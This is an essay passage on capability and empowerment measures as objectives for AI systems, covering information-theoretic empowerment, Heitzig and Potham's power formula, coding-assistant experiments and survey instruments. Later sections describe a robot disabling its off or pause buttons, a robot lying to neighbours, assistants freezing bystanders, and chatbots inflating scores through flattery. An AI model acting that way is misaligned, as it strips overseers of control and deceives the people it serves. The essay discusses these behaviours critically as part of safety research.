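The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has applied the approach to whole countries since 1990. Its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, examines which choices would make AI work for people and rejects attempts to predict what AI will do to them. It recommends that governments encourage uses of AI that complement workers, steer innovation towards expanding what people can do, and invest in education and health so that people can benefit. In one of its examples, people expected a decade ago that AI would replace radiologists, but demand for them remains as high as ever, and AI has improved their diagnoses.

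UNDP also calls for new benchmarks that measure how much AI contributes to human development. Most existing benchmarks test the model, and a model's scores can rise without people becoming able to do more. A benchmark for a tutoring system might instead test what its pupils can do a year later.

UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 61 percent expected AI to augment their work and 51 percent expected it to automate some of it. Older people were more likely than younger people to expect to lose control over their lives as AI spreads. These expectations can't show whether AI has expanded anyone's capabilities, but they suggest that many people think AI could take away control over their lives.

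### When options can't be ranked

A critic could object that a measure with many dimensions often can't rank two systems. Suppose one version of Jean's assistant uses cameras and gives her 8 for cooking and 5 for privacy, while another gives her 6 and 8. Neither is better on both goals, yet the company may have to choose one. The problem grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If two systems differed at random on each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, one would be better on all ten in only 1 of 512 comparisons on average. In practice, one system would be better on all ten more often than that, because health, education and control over one's life tend to improve together.

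The gaps can also cause the formula to miss a benefit. Before Jean had an assistant, her best options scored 2 for cooking and 9 for privacy, or 6 for cooking and 3 for privacy. Suppose a cheap assistant offered her only a compromise of 5 for cooking and 6 for privacy. She might be delighted, but London and Heidari's formula would show no improvement because the compromise doesn't beat either old option on both goals. This seems to be an oversight, since they say elsewhere that a new way to pursue one's plans is a benefit.

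One reply is that a partial ranking still rules out a lot, including the monitor that Jean can't switch off and any version that is worse on every goal. When neither of two versions ranks above the other, the company can often offer both and let Jean choose, which respects her judgement better than any formula would. This works for settings, but less well for a training run that has to produce a single model.

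Another reply is that people can settle many comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. Moving from the private version to the camera version gains 2 points for cooking and loses 3 for privacy, so it is worthwhile only if a point of cooking matters at least one and a half times as much as a point of privacy. If everyone consulted thinks a point of privacy matters at least as much as a point of cooking, the private version is better. Robeyns also mentions a proposal to weight each capability by how much it contributes to life satisfaction. That would complete the ranking, but it would also treat capabilities as a means to satisfaction.

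London and Heidari defend incompleteness on principle. A single score requires a rate at which each part of a life can be traded for any other, and some people reasonably deny that their own lives have such rates. This defence is persuasive as an account of Jean's values, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs one reward for each answer. The engineer could still use the two conditions to reject versions that break them.

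### When more options make things worse

Some capabilities are trivial, such as being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, and others are harmful. Ratti and Graves note that the capability to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing, and Robeyns gives the example of a husband's capability for domestic violence. Capability theorists can easily handle such cases because they don't have to promote every capability. They can describe all of them and select the ones worth expanding, while still recording the dangerous ones because they affect other people.

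The worry that a new option can hurt the person who has it is harder to answer. A system that only adds options always meets London and Heidari's two conditions, because everything the person had before is still available. A social media app that keeps Jean up until three in the morning would meet them, since she could in theory put it down. A feature that lets her share her location would meet them too, but once she has it, Karl can ask why she doesn't use it, and refusing may lead to an argument every week.

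A natural reply is that the systems in these examples also weaken or remove options. If the app wears down Jean's ability to stop, it has changed c, and an early night is no longer fully within her reach. If Karl now resents her silence, she can no longer keep her location private and stay on good terms with him. An evaluator applying the conditions would then detect the harm, but only if they already understood habits, temptation and family pressure well enough to describe Jean's options correctly. A company that wanted to approve its own app could describe those options more generously.

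### One person's gain and another's loss

London and Heidari's model assesses one person at a time. They acknowledge that it doesn't settle whose interests should come first, and warn that a product designed around the average user's plans could help many people who are already privileged. People's options can also depend on each other. Robeyns describes a couple in which either spouse could take a demanding job, but not both, because someone has to look after the baby. Assessing each spouse separately would count both jobs as available, even though the couple can take only one.

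Minimum levels give only limited guidance. Suppose a health service can use an AI system to raise ten patients from 4 to 5 on some capability, or to raise ten others from 1 to 4, and the minimum is 5. The first choice brings ten people up to the minimum. The second brings no one up to it but removes three times as much deprivation. Nussbaum answers that the government owes all twenty the minimum, which is right as a criticism of the budget but doesn't settle whom the health service should treat first. Her theory also leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the minimum.

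Capability theorists can reply that a measure shouldn't be expected to settle conflicts between people by itself. Anyone who measures resources or satisfaction also needs a separate rule for that. Sen also denies that societies need a complete rule. He argues that they can recognise and reduce particular injustices without agreeing on what perfect justice would be.

The reply is sound, but adding a rule is harder for capabilities than for money. Maximin requires the developer to find the worst-off person. If Lena scores 3 for health and 8 for affiliation, and Milo scores 8 and 3, nobody can say who is worse off without weighing health against affiliation, which Nussbaum says can't be done. A developer could avoid the question by applying maximin to each capability separately, helping Lena with her health and Milo with his isolation. But if there is only enough money to help one of them, someone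 still has to decide which capability matters more.

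## Empowerment as a quantity an AI system can maximise

London and Heidari's model leaves many of Jean's options unranked, and they advise against turning it into an automatic score. But an AI agent that plans its own actions needs a single number to maximise. Some researchers have tried to provide one by measuring how much a person can bring about, without judging which options are valuable.

### Counting what a person can change

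Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of preparedness that Polani had proposed in 2005 with Alexander Klyubin and Chrystopher Nehaniv. Empowerment is the channel capacity between someone's actions and what they can later perceive. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a line can carry. Here the person's action is the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives:

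empowerment = the largest possible value of I(action; later state)

I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the later state gives about which action the person took. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the person could use to choose an action.

Suppose Jean has a television remote with four buttons. If each button selects a different channel, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two buttons select the same channel, it falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If every button selects the same channel, it is zero. It is also zero if the television jumps to a random channel whatever she presses, because no one could then tell from the picture which button she chose.

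The formula needs no information about what Jean wants to watch. Salge and colleagues call it task-independent, and it can also describe money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status or the sugar around a bacterium. Empowerment is harder to calculate in larger problems. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that the usual algorithm has to estimate the effects of actions by sampling and then search for the best mixture of actions, which is too slow for a working robot. Later researchers have mostly used approximations.

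An assistant that maximised Jean's empowerment could serve her badly. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can offer one of two interfaces:

- A board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
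- A working interface that lets the person attain any of the four goals. They can attain one at the first, second or third step, or attain none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

The assistant would choose the useless switches. Adding switches can make the difference arbitrarily large. Channel capacity also stays the same if someone rewires Jean's remote so that every button selects the wrong TV channel, since one can still tell from the picture which button she pressed.

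### Counting the goals a person could attain

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham published in August 2026, puts goals back into the measure. A goal is any condition of the world that someone might want, such as being at the library. The robot estimates a number, C, for each possible goal, without trying to learn which goals Jean has. C is the chance that she would attain the goal if she tried, discounted for delay. If the discount factor is 0.9 per step and a bus is certain to get her to the library in three steps, C is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot bases its estimate on a model of how people pursue goals, including their mistakes, habits and expectations of one another.

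Jean's individual power is

I = log₂ (C₁ᶻ + C₂ᶻ + … )

with one term for each possible goal. The exponent z determines how much reliability matters. Ignoring delays and setting z to 2 gives these results:

| Jean's situation | Sum | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each certain if she tries | 4 | 2 |
| Two goals, each certain if she tries | 2 | 1 |
| Four goals, each with a 50 percent chance if she tries | 1 | 0 |
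| Four goals, one of which comes about at random whatever she does | 1/4 | −2 |

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from axioms. One is that only the attainability of the goals matters, not what they are, so every goal counts equally. Another is that power in unrelated parts of life adds up, which requires a logarithm. If Jean can choose among four recipes and, separately, between two films, she has 2 + 1 = 3 bits. A third is that she gains power when a goal she can already attain fairly reliably becomes more reliable and a less reliable one becomes less reliable by the same amount. This requires z to be greater than 1.

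The axioms don't settle the value of z. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because complete control over four outcomes then scores as far above zero as complete randomness scores below it. This symmetry is not a compelling reason, since someone with four 50 percent chances of a job might reasonably feel better off than someone with one certain job, yet both score zero when z is 2. The axioms also allow several formulas for C, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

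The axiom about reliability conflicts with Nussbaum's theory. Suppose that, if she tries, Jean has a 50 percent chance of staying healthy and a 50 percent chance of keeping up her friendships. Together these add 0.5 to the sum. If a robot made her certain to keep up her friendships but left her no chance of staying healthy, they would add 1. By this measure she would have gained power, but Nussbaum would say that no amount of friendship makes up for falling below the minimum for health.

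### Sharing power among people

The objective treats inequality between people quite differently. It combines their individual powers into

P = −log₂ (2^(−kI₁) + 2^(−kI₂) + … )

where a larger k gives more protection to people with little power. When k is 1, each term is simply 1 divided by a person's effective number of options. If one person has 3 bits and another has 1, they have eight options and two, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625, and P is about 0.68. If both have 2 bits, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and P is 1. The equal division wins although it provides eight options in all instead of ten.

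Heitzig and Potham again derive the form from axioms, which include treating everyone alike, preferring transfers from the more powerful to the less powerful, and ignoring anyone whose power is unlimited. A robot dividing money between two people would therefore split it equally if each person's power rose in proportion to their money. It would concentrate it on one of them only if power rose much faster than money.

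The formula also limits how far a robot can sacrifice one person for others. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, a choice between two options. Taking away one person's last choice can't be justified by any gain to n others if

n ≤ 2ᵏ − 1

With k at 1, the rule protects the person against the interests of one other, but not of two. If Jean went from two options to one while two neighbours each went from two to eight, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, so P would rise. Protecting her against a million others would take a k of about 20. The rule is then close to maximin, since the least powerful person almost entirely determines P.

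The robot's final score is long-term power, which combines P over all future times, giving less weight to distant times and penalising uneven or uncertain futures. The robot maximises this score only softly, meaning it usually but not always takes the highest-scoring action. With the setting Heitzig and Potham used in an earlier experiment, an action worth one bit more than another would be 32 times as likely to be chosen. They avoid full maximisation because the score almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it could seriously damage those aspects.

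### How many choices to offer

Because the measure takes account of people's mistakes, a robot that uses it won't offer unlimited choice. Suppose an assistant shows Jean a menu of recipes, and she is e³, or about 20, times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other one. More recipes make it more likely that the menu contains what she wants, but also that she picks the wrong one:

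| Recipes on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Jean's power (z = 2) | Bits if she made no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of recipes to offer is about (eᵇ − 1)/(z − 1), where b measures how accurately the person chooses. For Jean, b is 3 and z is 2, which gives 19 recipes. A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding more. Yet 19 still seems too many if she gets the wrong dinner nearly half the time. Raising z to 3 would shorten the menu to about ten recipes and raise her chance of getting the right one to about 70 percent.

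The same reasoning gives the robot a reason to check its instructions. In one model, a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation once before it acts. The robot would also commit to its behaviour in advance, for example by labelling its buttons truthfully, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They put a simulated robot and a simulated person in a small grid of cells. A locked door stood between the person and their goal, and the robot didn't know which cell the goal was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It learned these steps without being rewarded for any of them individually, because opening the door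 let the person reach more cells. The result shows that the method can work with one person in a tiny world, but Heitzig and Potham say trials with real people in large environments are still badly needed.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a much simpler version of empowerment to language models that suggest code. Programmers often complain that an assistant begins well and then writes a long block based on a wrong guess. The researchers reasoned that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

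The training data for such an assistant came from existing programs, each cut off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely each following token was. Suppose it gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. The probability of the whole continuation is 0.95 after two tokens, 0.90 after three and 0.36 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and stop. This method needs no user ratings or guesses about what users are trying to build.

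The researchers first tested the method on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. When Google's Gemma played the programmer, it solved 17.6 percent of the problems with help from a small Llama assistant trained this way, and 7 percent with the best alternative version of that assistant. The alternatives included the untrained model and models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens.

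Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One had the new training, with a looser threshold than in the simulation. The other was the model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
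| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would rather use the assistant trained to empower them. Sixty-one percent found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

This is encouraging evidence that an assistant should finish the obvious part and then hand back control, but weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective. Ellis and colleagues describe their calculation as a rough approximation, and it measures how predictable the text is, not how many goals the programmer can attain. The human trial also judged the assistants mostly by what people accepted and preferred, which is a form of approval. The better test of empowerment is whether people could build more of what they wanted, which only the simulation addressed. All the problems came from competitive programming, where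 the aim is clear from the start, whereas in ordinary software work a predictable line can still be the wrong one.

### When help for one person restricts another

An assistant that empowers its user can take power away from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to meet, even though the assistant has no goal of hindering them.

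The researchers studied this effect in simulated grids of 5 by 5 cells, with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way or into it. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often it was lower, across 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant:

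| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed bystanders by getting in their way, and others by failing to help them. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the session. In another case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

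Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, probably because a moving bystander interfered with their plans. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, since they already assumed the bystander would move at random. Goal-agnostic help was therefore safer here, at least when the assistant was powerful. The lower percentages are harder to interpret because the definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that affected bystanders at random might score close to 50 percent. The 96 percent figure and the observed blocking are more convincing.

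Yang and colleagues tried to protect the bystander by having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user attained fewer goals. The researchers weighted both people equally and acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the weights. Heitzig and Potham's formula for P would supply weights that favour whoever has less power, but someone must still decide whom to include. An office assistant, for example, might have to model everyone who needs a meeting room.

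### Who writes the list of goals

Measuring power avoids several problems with measuring satisfaction. An assistant can raise its ratings by praising Jean, but praise doesn't make Jean any more able to get to the library. A tutor would also get no credit for persuading Chen to expect less, because the measure counts what Chen could attain by trying, whether or not Chen still wants it. Developers who learn an objective from people's preferences don't have this protection when people have come to want less.

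The protection depends on the list of possible goals. Suppose a developer lists sixteen goals for Jean. One is getting to hospital, and each of the others is having a particular ringtone on her phone. An assistant that offers every ringtone but no way to reach the hospital gives her log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, while one that gets her to hospital and offers a single ringtone gives her 1 bit. Requiring goals was meant to stop a robot from counting trivial options, but it still counts them if the list includes trivial goals, because the axioms treat all goals alike.

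Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals. They think this is easier than compiling a list of fundamental capabilities, which London and Heidari's model requires. It would probably remove most of the ringtones from the list, but a developer would still have to decide how finely to divide goals. If having each of fifteen ringtones is a separate goal, ringtones count fifteen times and "being healthy" counts once. Nussbaum makes this choice openly in her list, in terms that people can dispute. People would have less opportunity to object if the list were extracted from a language model.

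Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, add that a robot maximising attainable goals can exploit how the list of goals was chosen. They don't consider any of the measures they study safe as an objective by itself. For AI products already in use, they propose monitoring how often people attain the goals they pursue, compared with how often they would by chance. They advise against training on the result, since training would corrupt it.

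### False beliefs and the off switch

A robot's estimate of Jean's power can be no more accurate than its model of her. If it overestimated how accurately she chooses and set b to 5 instead of 3, it would offer her 147 recipes and expect her to manage well. She would pick the one she wanted only 12 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they call wishful thinking, and ask independent researchers to look for such failures.

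Even with an accurate model, the robot might deceive people. For example, two neighbours who share a well might each be willing to save water only if the other does. Both could do more with their lives if both saved, so the robot has a reason to tell each of them, falsely, that the other has already started. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this incentive and suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own predictions. London and Heidari would count the lie as a wrong in itself.

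The robot may also resist removal. Heitzig and Potham model one with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working button gives the person more control, but pressing it takes away the robot's help, temporarily or for good. In most cases the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or estimates that its help is too valuable to interrupt. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then allows pausing only if the chance of being paused at any step is below about one in eleven.

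Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's power as the robot measures it. This defence is weak because the measurement may be wrong. People most need to remove a robot when it misjudges what it does for them, and a robot that overrates its own help is especially likely to disable the button. A developer could sensibly require a working off switch as a fixed rule outside the objective, but that gives up part of the hope that safe behaviour would follow from the objective alone. Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the robot plan as though it could break down at any time, to stop people from becoming too dependent on it.

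### Adding what people want

Heitzig and Potham began with the idea that a robot could be useful without knowing anyone's actual goals, but they note that it could also weight each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update the weights as it learns. In the ringtone example, suppose Jean's behaviour suggests a 90 percent chance that she wants to reach the hospital, and the fifteen ringtones share the remaining 10 percent. Before the logarithm, the assistant that offers only ringtones scores 0.1, and the one that gets her to hospital scores about 0.91.

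The faster the weights change, the more the robot resembles an ordinary assistant that tries to work out what its user wants. It then has the same trouble with Chen, who never attempts anything difficult and so gives no sign of wanting to. A robot that learned slowly, and never let the weight of any serious goal fall to zero, would keep some of Chen's harder options open. Deciding how much weight to leave on a goal Chen has shown no interest in requires a judgement about what is good for Chen, which neither the axioms nor Chen's behaviour can supply.

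## Measuring capabilities in real populations

Economists have mostly used surveys, rather than formal models, to measure capabilities and compare medical treatments, social services and whole countries. A developer could reuse their survey questions, but a survey that works for judging a health service every few years may be unsuitable for guiding an AI system that changes every few weeks.

Capability sets are hard to measure because they consist mostly of things people haven't done. If Chen has never taken a chemistry class, his school record can't show whether he could have passed one. Researchers have to ask him or infer it from what he has done. Robeyns notes that functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities. The health economist Richard Cookson dismissed estimating capability sets directly as unfeasible at the time, according to *Outcome Measurement in Economic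 Evaluations of Public Health Interventions*. Other researchers have settled for measuring a few broad capabilities or counting serious deprivations.

### Five questions about what a person can do

ICECAP-A is a short questionnaire that health economists designed for adults in general. Its developers interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives and identified five attributes, as *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* recounts. For each attribute, people choose one of four levels, from no capability to full capability. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible states. Each answer has a value, and a person's score is the sum of the five:

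| What the person is able to do | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel settled and secure (stability) | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Have love, friendship and support (attachment) | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Be independent (autonomy) | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achieve and progress (achievement) | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Have enjoyment and pleasure (enjoyment) | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

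The values come from Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*. They showed 413 British adults 16 imaginary lives each and asked which attribute was the best thing about each life and which was the worst. Answers that people often picked as best got high values. The researchers then rescaled the values so that no capability scores 0 and full capability scores 1.

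In one of their examples, a person at levels 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1, in the order of the table, scores 0.32. After improving to levels 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2, the person scores 0.82. Gains from low levels usually add more to the score than gains from high levels. Going from no love and friendship to a little adds 0.12, while going from quite a lot to a lot adds 0.04. A developer who simply maximised the total would therefore have some reason to help people with few capabilities first.

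A defender of preference satisfaction could point out that these values are just the preferences of 413 people. The values also show signs of the problem capability theorists hoped to avoid, since lonelier people put less weight on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. This may be because people who care less about friendship end up with fewer friends, or because lonely people, like Elster's fox, have stopped valuing what they can't get. Adding the values together also permits trade-offs that Nussbaum rejects. Someone with no love, friendship or support but full capability in everything else scores 0.75, while someone at level 2 on every capability scores 0.44.

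The evidence that the scores measure something real is fairly good. *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* (Rohrbach, Dingemans and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 941 Dutch adults. Scores differed as expected between groups, such as people with and without a chronic illness, and correlated at 0.60 with a standard health measure. About four weeks later, 208 people whose health hadn't changed answered again, and the agreement between their two scores was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. In the UK, *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014) found only moderate consistency over two weeks, somewhat lower than for reports of health.

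Health economists use the questionnaires because measures of health miss some benefits. Flynn and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair, which doesn't improve an older person's health but makes them much more independent. Decision-making bodies in the Netherlands and the UK have suggested using ICECAP-O, a version for older people, in economic evaluations. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* (Proud, McLoughlin and Kinghorn, 2019) reports that 21 studies had used it this way by October 2018.

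### Whether people can tell what they could do from what they do

The ICECAP-A questionnaire is about capabilities, but people may answer by describing their lives as they are. In *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) had 34 people think aloud as they filled it in. Most managed well, with errors or struggles in 16 of 170 answers. One participant said they could be independent in many things but chose to be independent in only a few, which is the distinction the questionnaire relies on. Others stumbled over the word "can", including one who wondered whether the question about love and friendship was about being worthy of it.

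Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, reworded the questionnaire to ask 943 people both what they were able to do (capability) and what they actually did (functioning). The two answers were the same in 86 percent of cases. Capability was higher in 12 percent, and functioning in 2 percent, though functioning should never exceed capability. About a third of respondents reported more capability than functioning for at least one attribute, most often achievement. Most of the sample were relatives of people who had had meningitis, so these rates may not hold for the general public.

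One explanation is that most people do about as much as they can in such broad areas of life. Another is that they infer what they can do from what they have done, so Chen, who has never studied chemistry, would report that he couldn't. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. More specific questions don't necessarily help. *Better assessment of physical function* compared "Are you able to" with "Did you" for six activities, such as climbing stairs, and found a clear difference only for hammering a nail.

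Still, the choice between the two questions could change who gets help. Al‐Janabi found that reported capability varied more with education, while functioning varied more with health. A service that ranked people by capability rather than functioning might therefore give more weight to poor schooling and less to illness.

### Asking people why they go without

A longer survey can ask about the reasons behind what people do. Anand, Hunter and colleagues wrote more than 60 questions to cover Nussbaum's ten capabilities in *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009). The survey took about 20 minutes, and 1,048 people in the UK answered it online in February 2005.

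Some questions are directly about freedom, such as whether people can take part in political activities that affect their lives if they want to. Others are about why people don't do something. Someone who doesn't meet friends or family for a drink or a meal at least once a month scores 0 if they can't afford it, but 1 if they choose not to. A vegetarian who never eats meat or fish scores the same for nutrition as someone who eats them often. These questions distinguish a person who fasts from one who starves, which a record of behaviour can't do.

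The scoring depends on what the researchers count as a constraint. Someone who lacks the time to see friends also scores 1, as if they had chosen not to go, though a single parent with two jobs might not consider it a choice. An AI scheduling assistant that freed two evenings a month for this parent would not raise the score, even if the parent then saw friends for the first time in a year.

Many of the other questions measure functionings, such as whether people have suffered a violent assault, how often they use their imagination and whether they have lost sleep over worry. A person who has never suffered an assault may live somewhere safe, or may be too frightened to go out. Anand and colleagues also ask how safe people feel when walking near their homes, but feeling safe isn't the same as being safe.

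The researchers tested their indicators by checking which ones were associated with life satisfaction. In a simplified model, 17 indicators from many areas of life had a statistically significant association. This suggests that the questions cover things that matter to people, but satisfaction is a poor standard for deciding which capabilities count. In the full model, freedom of political expression had almost no association with satisfaction. A developer who weighted capabilities by these results would give it almost no importance, although few people would want an assistant that ignored it.

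### Counting serious deprivations

The Alkire-Foster method requires much less information, because it ignores how far people are above a minimum. It comes from Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, and governments and international organisations use it to measure poverty. UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty in Pakistan* is one example. The calculation has four steps:

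1. Choose dimensions, such as health and schooling, and give each a weight.
2. Set a cutoff for each dimension. A person below it is deprived in that dimension.
3. Set a second cutoff for how many weighted deprivations make someone poor.
4. Multiply H, the share of people who are poor, by A, the average share of the weighted dimensions in which poor people are deprived.

The index is therefore

M₀ = H × A

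Suppose ten people live in a village, there are four equally weighted dimensions, and anyone deprived in at least two is poor. Four people are deprived in two dimensions each, two people in one, and the rest in none. Then H is 0.4, A is 0.5, and the index is 0.2. The table shows how it responds to three separate changes:

| Change | H | A | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A poor person becomes deprived in a third dimension | 0.4 | 0.5625 | 0.225 |
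| A poor person escapes one of two deprivations | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Someone who isn't poor escapes their only deprivation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A simple count of poor people would miss the first of these changes. The index also works with answers that researchers can rank but not measure, such as "fair" or "good" health, because they need only judge who falls below each cutoff. It can show which dimensions and groups contribute most to poverty.

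Alkire and Foster applied the method to 45,884 American adults, using income, self-reported health, health insurance and schooling. Hispanic people made up 37.5 percent of those with incomes below the poverty line but 46.6 percent of those deprived in at least two dimensions, largely because many lacked insurance or a high school diploma. An agency that looked only at income would have underestimated their share of the deprived population.

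These data cover functionings, such as health and schooling, and resources, such as income and insurance, so they don't measure capabilities directly. Alkire and Foster say only that deprivation in a valued functioning is "suggestive" of a missing capability. But the inference is more reliable for serious deprivations than for small differences, which more often reflect choice. Few people choose bad health, whereas many well-educated people choose different jobs.

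### Four tests for an optimisation target

A measure can be good enough for research but still be a bad target for an AI system. A target has to be available often enough to guide the system, show what the system caused, mean the same thing for different people, and remain accurate when the system is rewarded for raising it. The three methods have trouble with all four requirements.

If a developer asked the five ICECAP-A questions every month, the changes in each person's answers would mostly be noise. Among the Dutch participants whose health hadn't changed, the difference between their two scores had a standard deviation of 0.084, so an individual's score would have to change by about 0.16 before anyone could be confident that the change was real. On the UK values, moving from level 3 to level 4 on all five attributes adds only 0.15. Rohrbach and colleagues report a much smaller measurement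 error, 0.0039, but they seem to have left out a square root, because the spread of their data implies about 0.06.

Long surveys and poverty statistics arrive even less often. Suppose a tutoring system starts giving away answers in March and pupils slowly lose the ability to solve problems alone. A survey in September might detect the loss, but by then the developer could have changed the system ten times. The formal measures of power that Heitzig and Potham propose avoid this delay because a robot can recalculate them before every action. However, they are only as accurate as the robot's model of the world.

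People gain and lose capabilities for many reasons besides software, so a change among an AI product's users may have another cause. One way to link a change to an event is to ask people to recall their capabilities before it. In *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing in the first year*, people in the UK, Australia and the Netherlands filled in the ICECAP-A questionnaire three times in one sitting, for the present, the first COVID-19 lockdown and the time before it. If a company used this method to evaluate an AI product, users who believed the product had helped them might remember their earlier lives as worse than they were.

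Random assignment solves this problem, but the groups have to be large. If an assistant lifts one user in ten from level 3 to level 4 on achievement, the average score rises by only 0.0022. Given how much scores vary between people in the Dutch survey, a trial would need about 63,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. Comparing each person's change from an earlier score could reduce that number to about 23,000. A large company could recruit that many people to compare two versions, but not to test single replies.

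**Comparability.** Two people with the same capabilities may answer the same question differently. One pensioner in the think-aloud study said there wasn't much chance of achieving things at their age. Another person of the same age might think of learning to paint and choose the top level. If Chen expects little, he may say that he can achieve in all aspects of life, while Ana, who has the same opportunities but more ambition, chooses a lower level. A city that applied maximin to their answers, giving priority to the person with the lowest score, would give the extra help to Ana.

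Translation makes capabilities harder to measure. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* explains that the Chinese version of ICECAP-A replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness". The study used the British values because there were none for China, although Flynn and colleagues recommend estimating separate values for each country. A global company that ranked its users by the British values would apply British priorities to everyone. The Alkire-Foster method is less vulnerable to these problems when its dimensions are facts such as years of schooling, but a diploma may be much weaker evidence of learning in one school system than in another.

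Raising people's confidence may be the easiest way to game ICECAP-A scores. In the Dutch survey, the scores had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure of self-efficacy that included the feeling that life is full of possibilities. This is reasonable in a questionnaire for patients, since people who can do more usually feel that they can. But a chatbot rewarded for the score could tell a struggling programmer that she has mastered her trade. If this moved her answer on achievement from level 2 to level 3, her score would rise by 0.07 although she could do nothing new. Anthropic's question to Claude users about how capable they felt has the same weakness.

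Because the survey by Anand and colleagues records people's reasons for not doing something, an assistant could also raise the score of someone who can't afford to see friends by persuading them that going out was never much fun. The assistant would then be rewarded for creating an adaptive preference.

Rewarding an AI system for lowering the Alkire-Foster index would not encourage it to flatter anyone if the data came from official records, but it would encourage the system to be selective about whom it helps. In the village, removing one deprivation from a person with two lowers the index by 0.05, because that person is no longer poor and their remaining deprivation stops counting. Removing one from a person with three lowers the index by only 0.025. A system that assigned social workers to cases would therefore tend to leave the most deprived people until last. It could also enrol people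 in the cheapest insurance that met the cutoff, even if the policy covered almost nothing.

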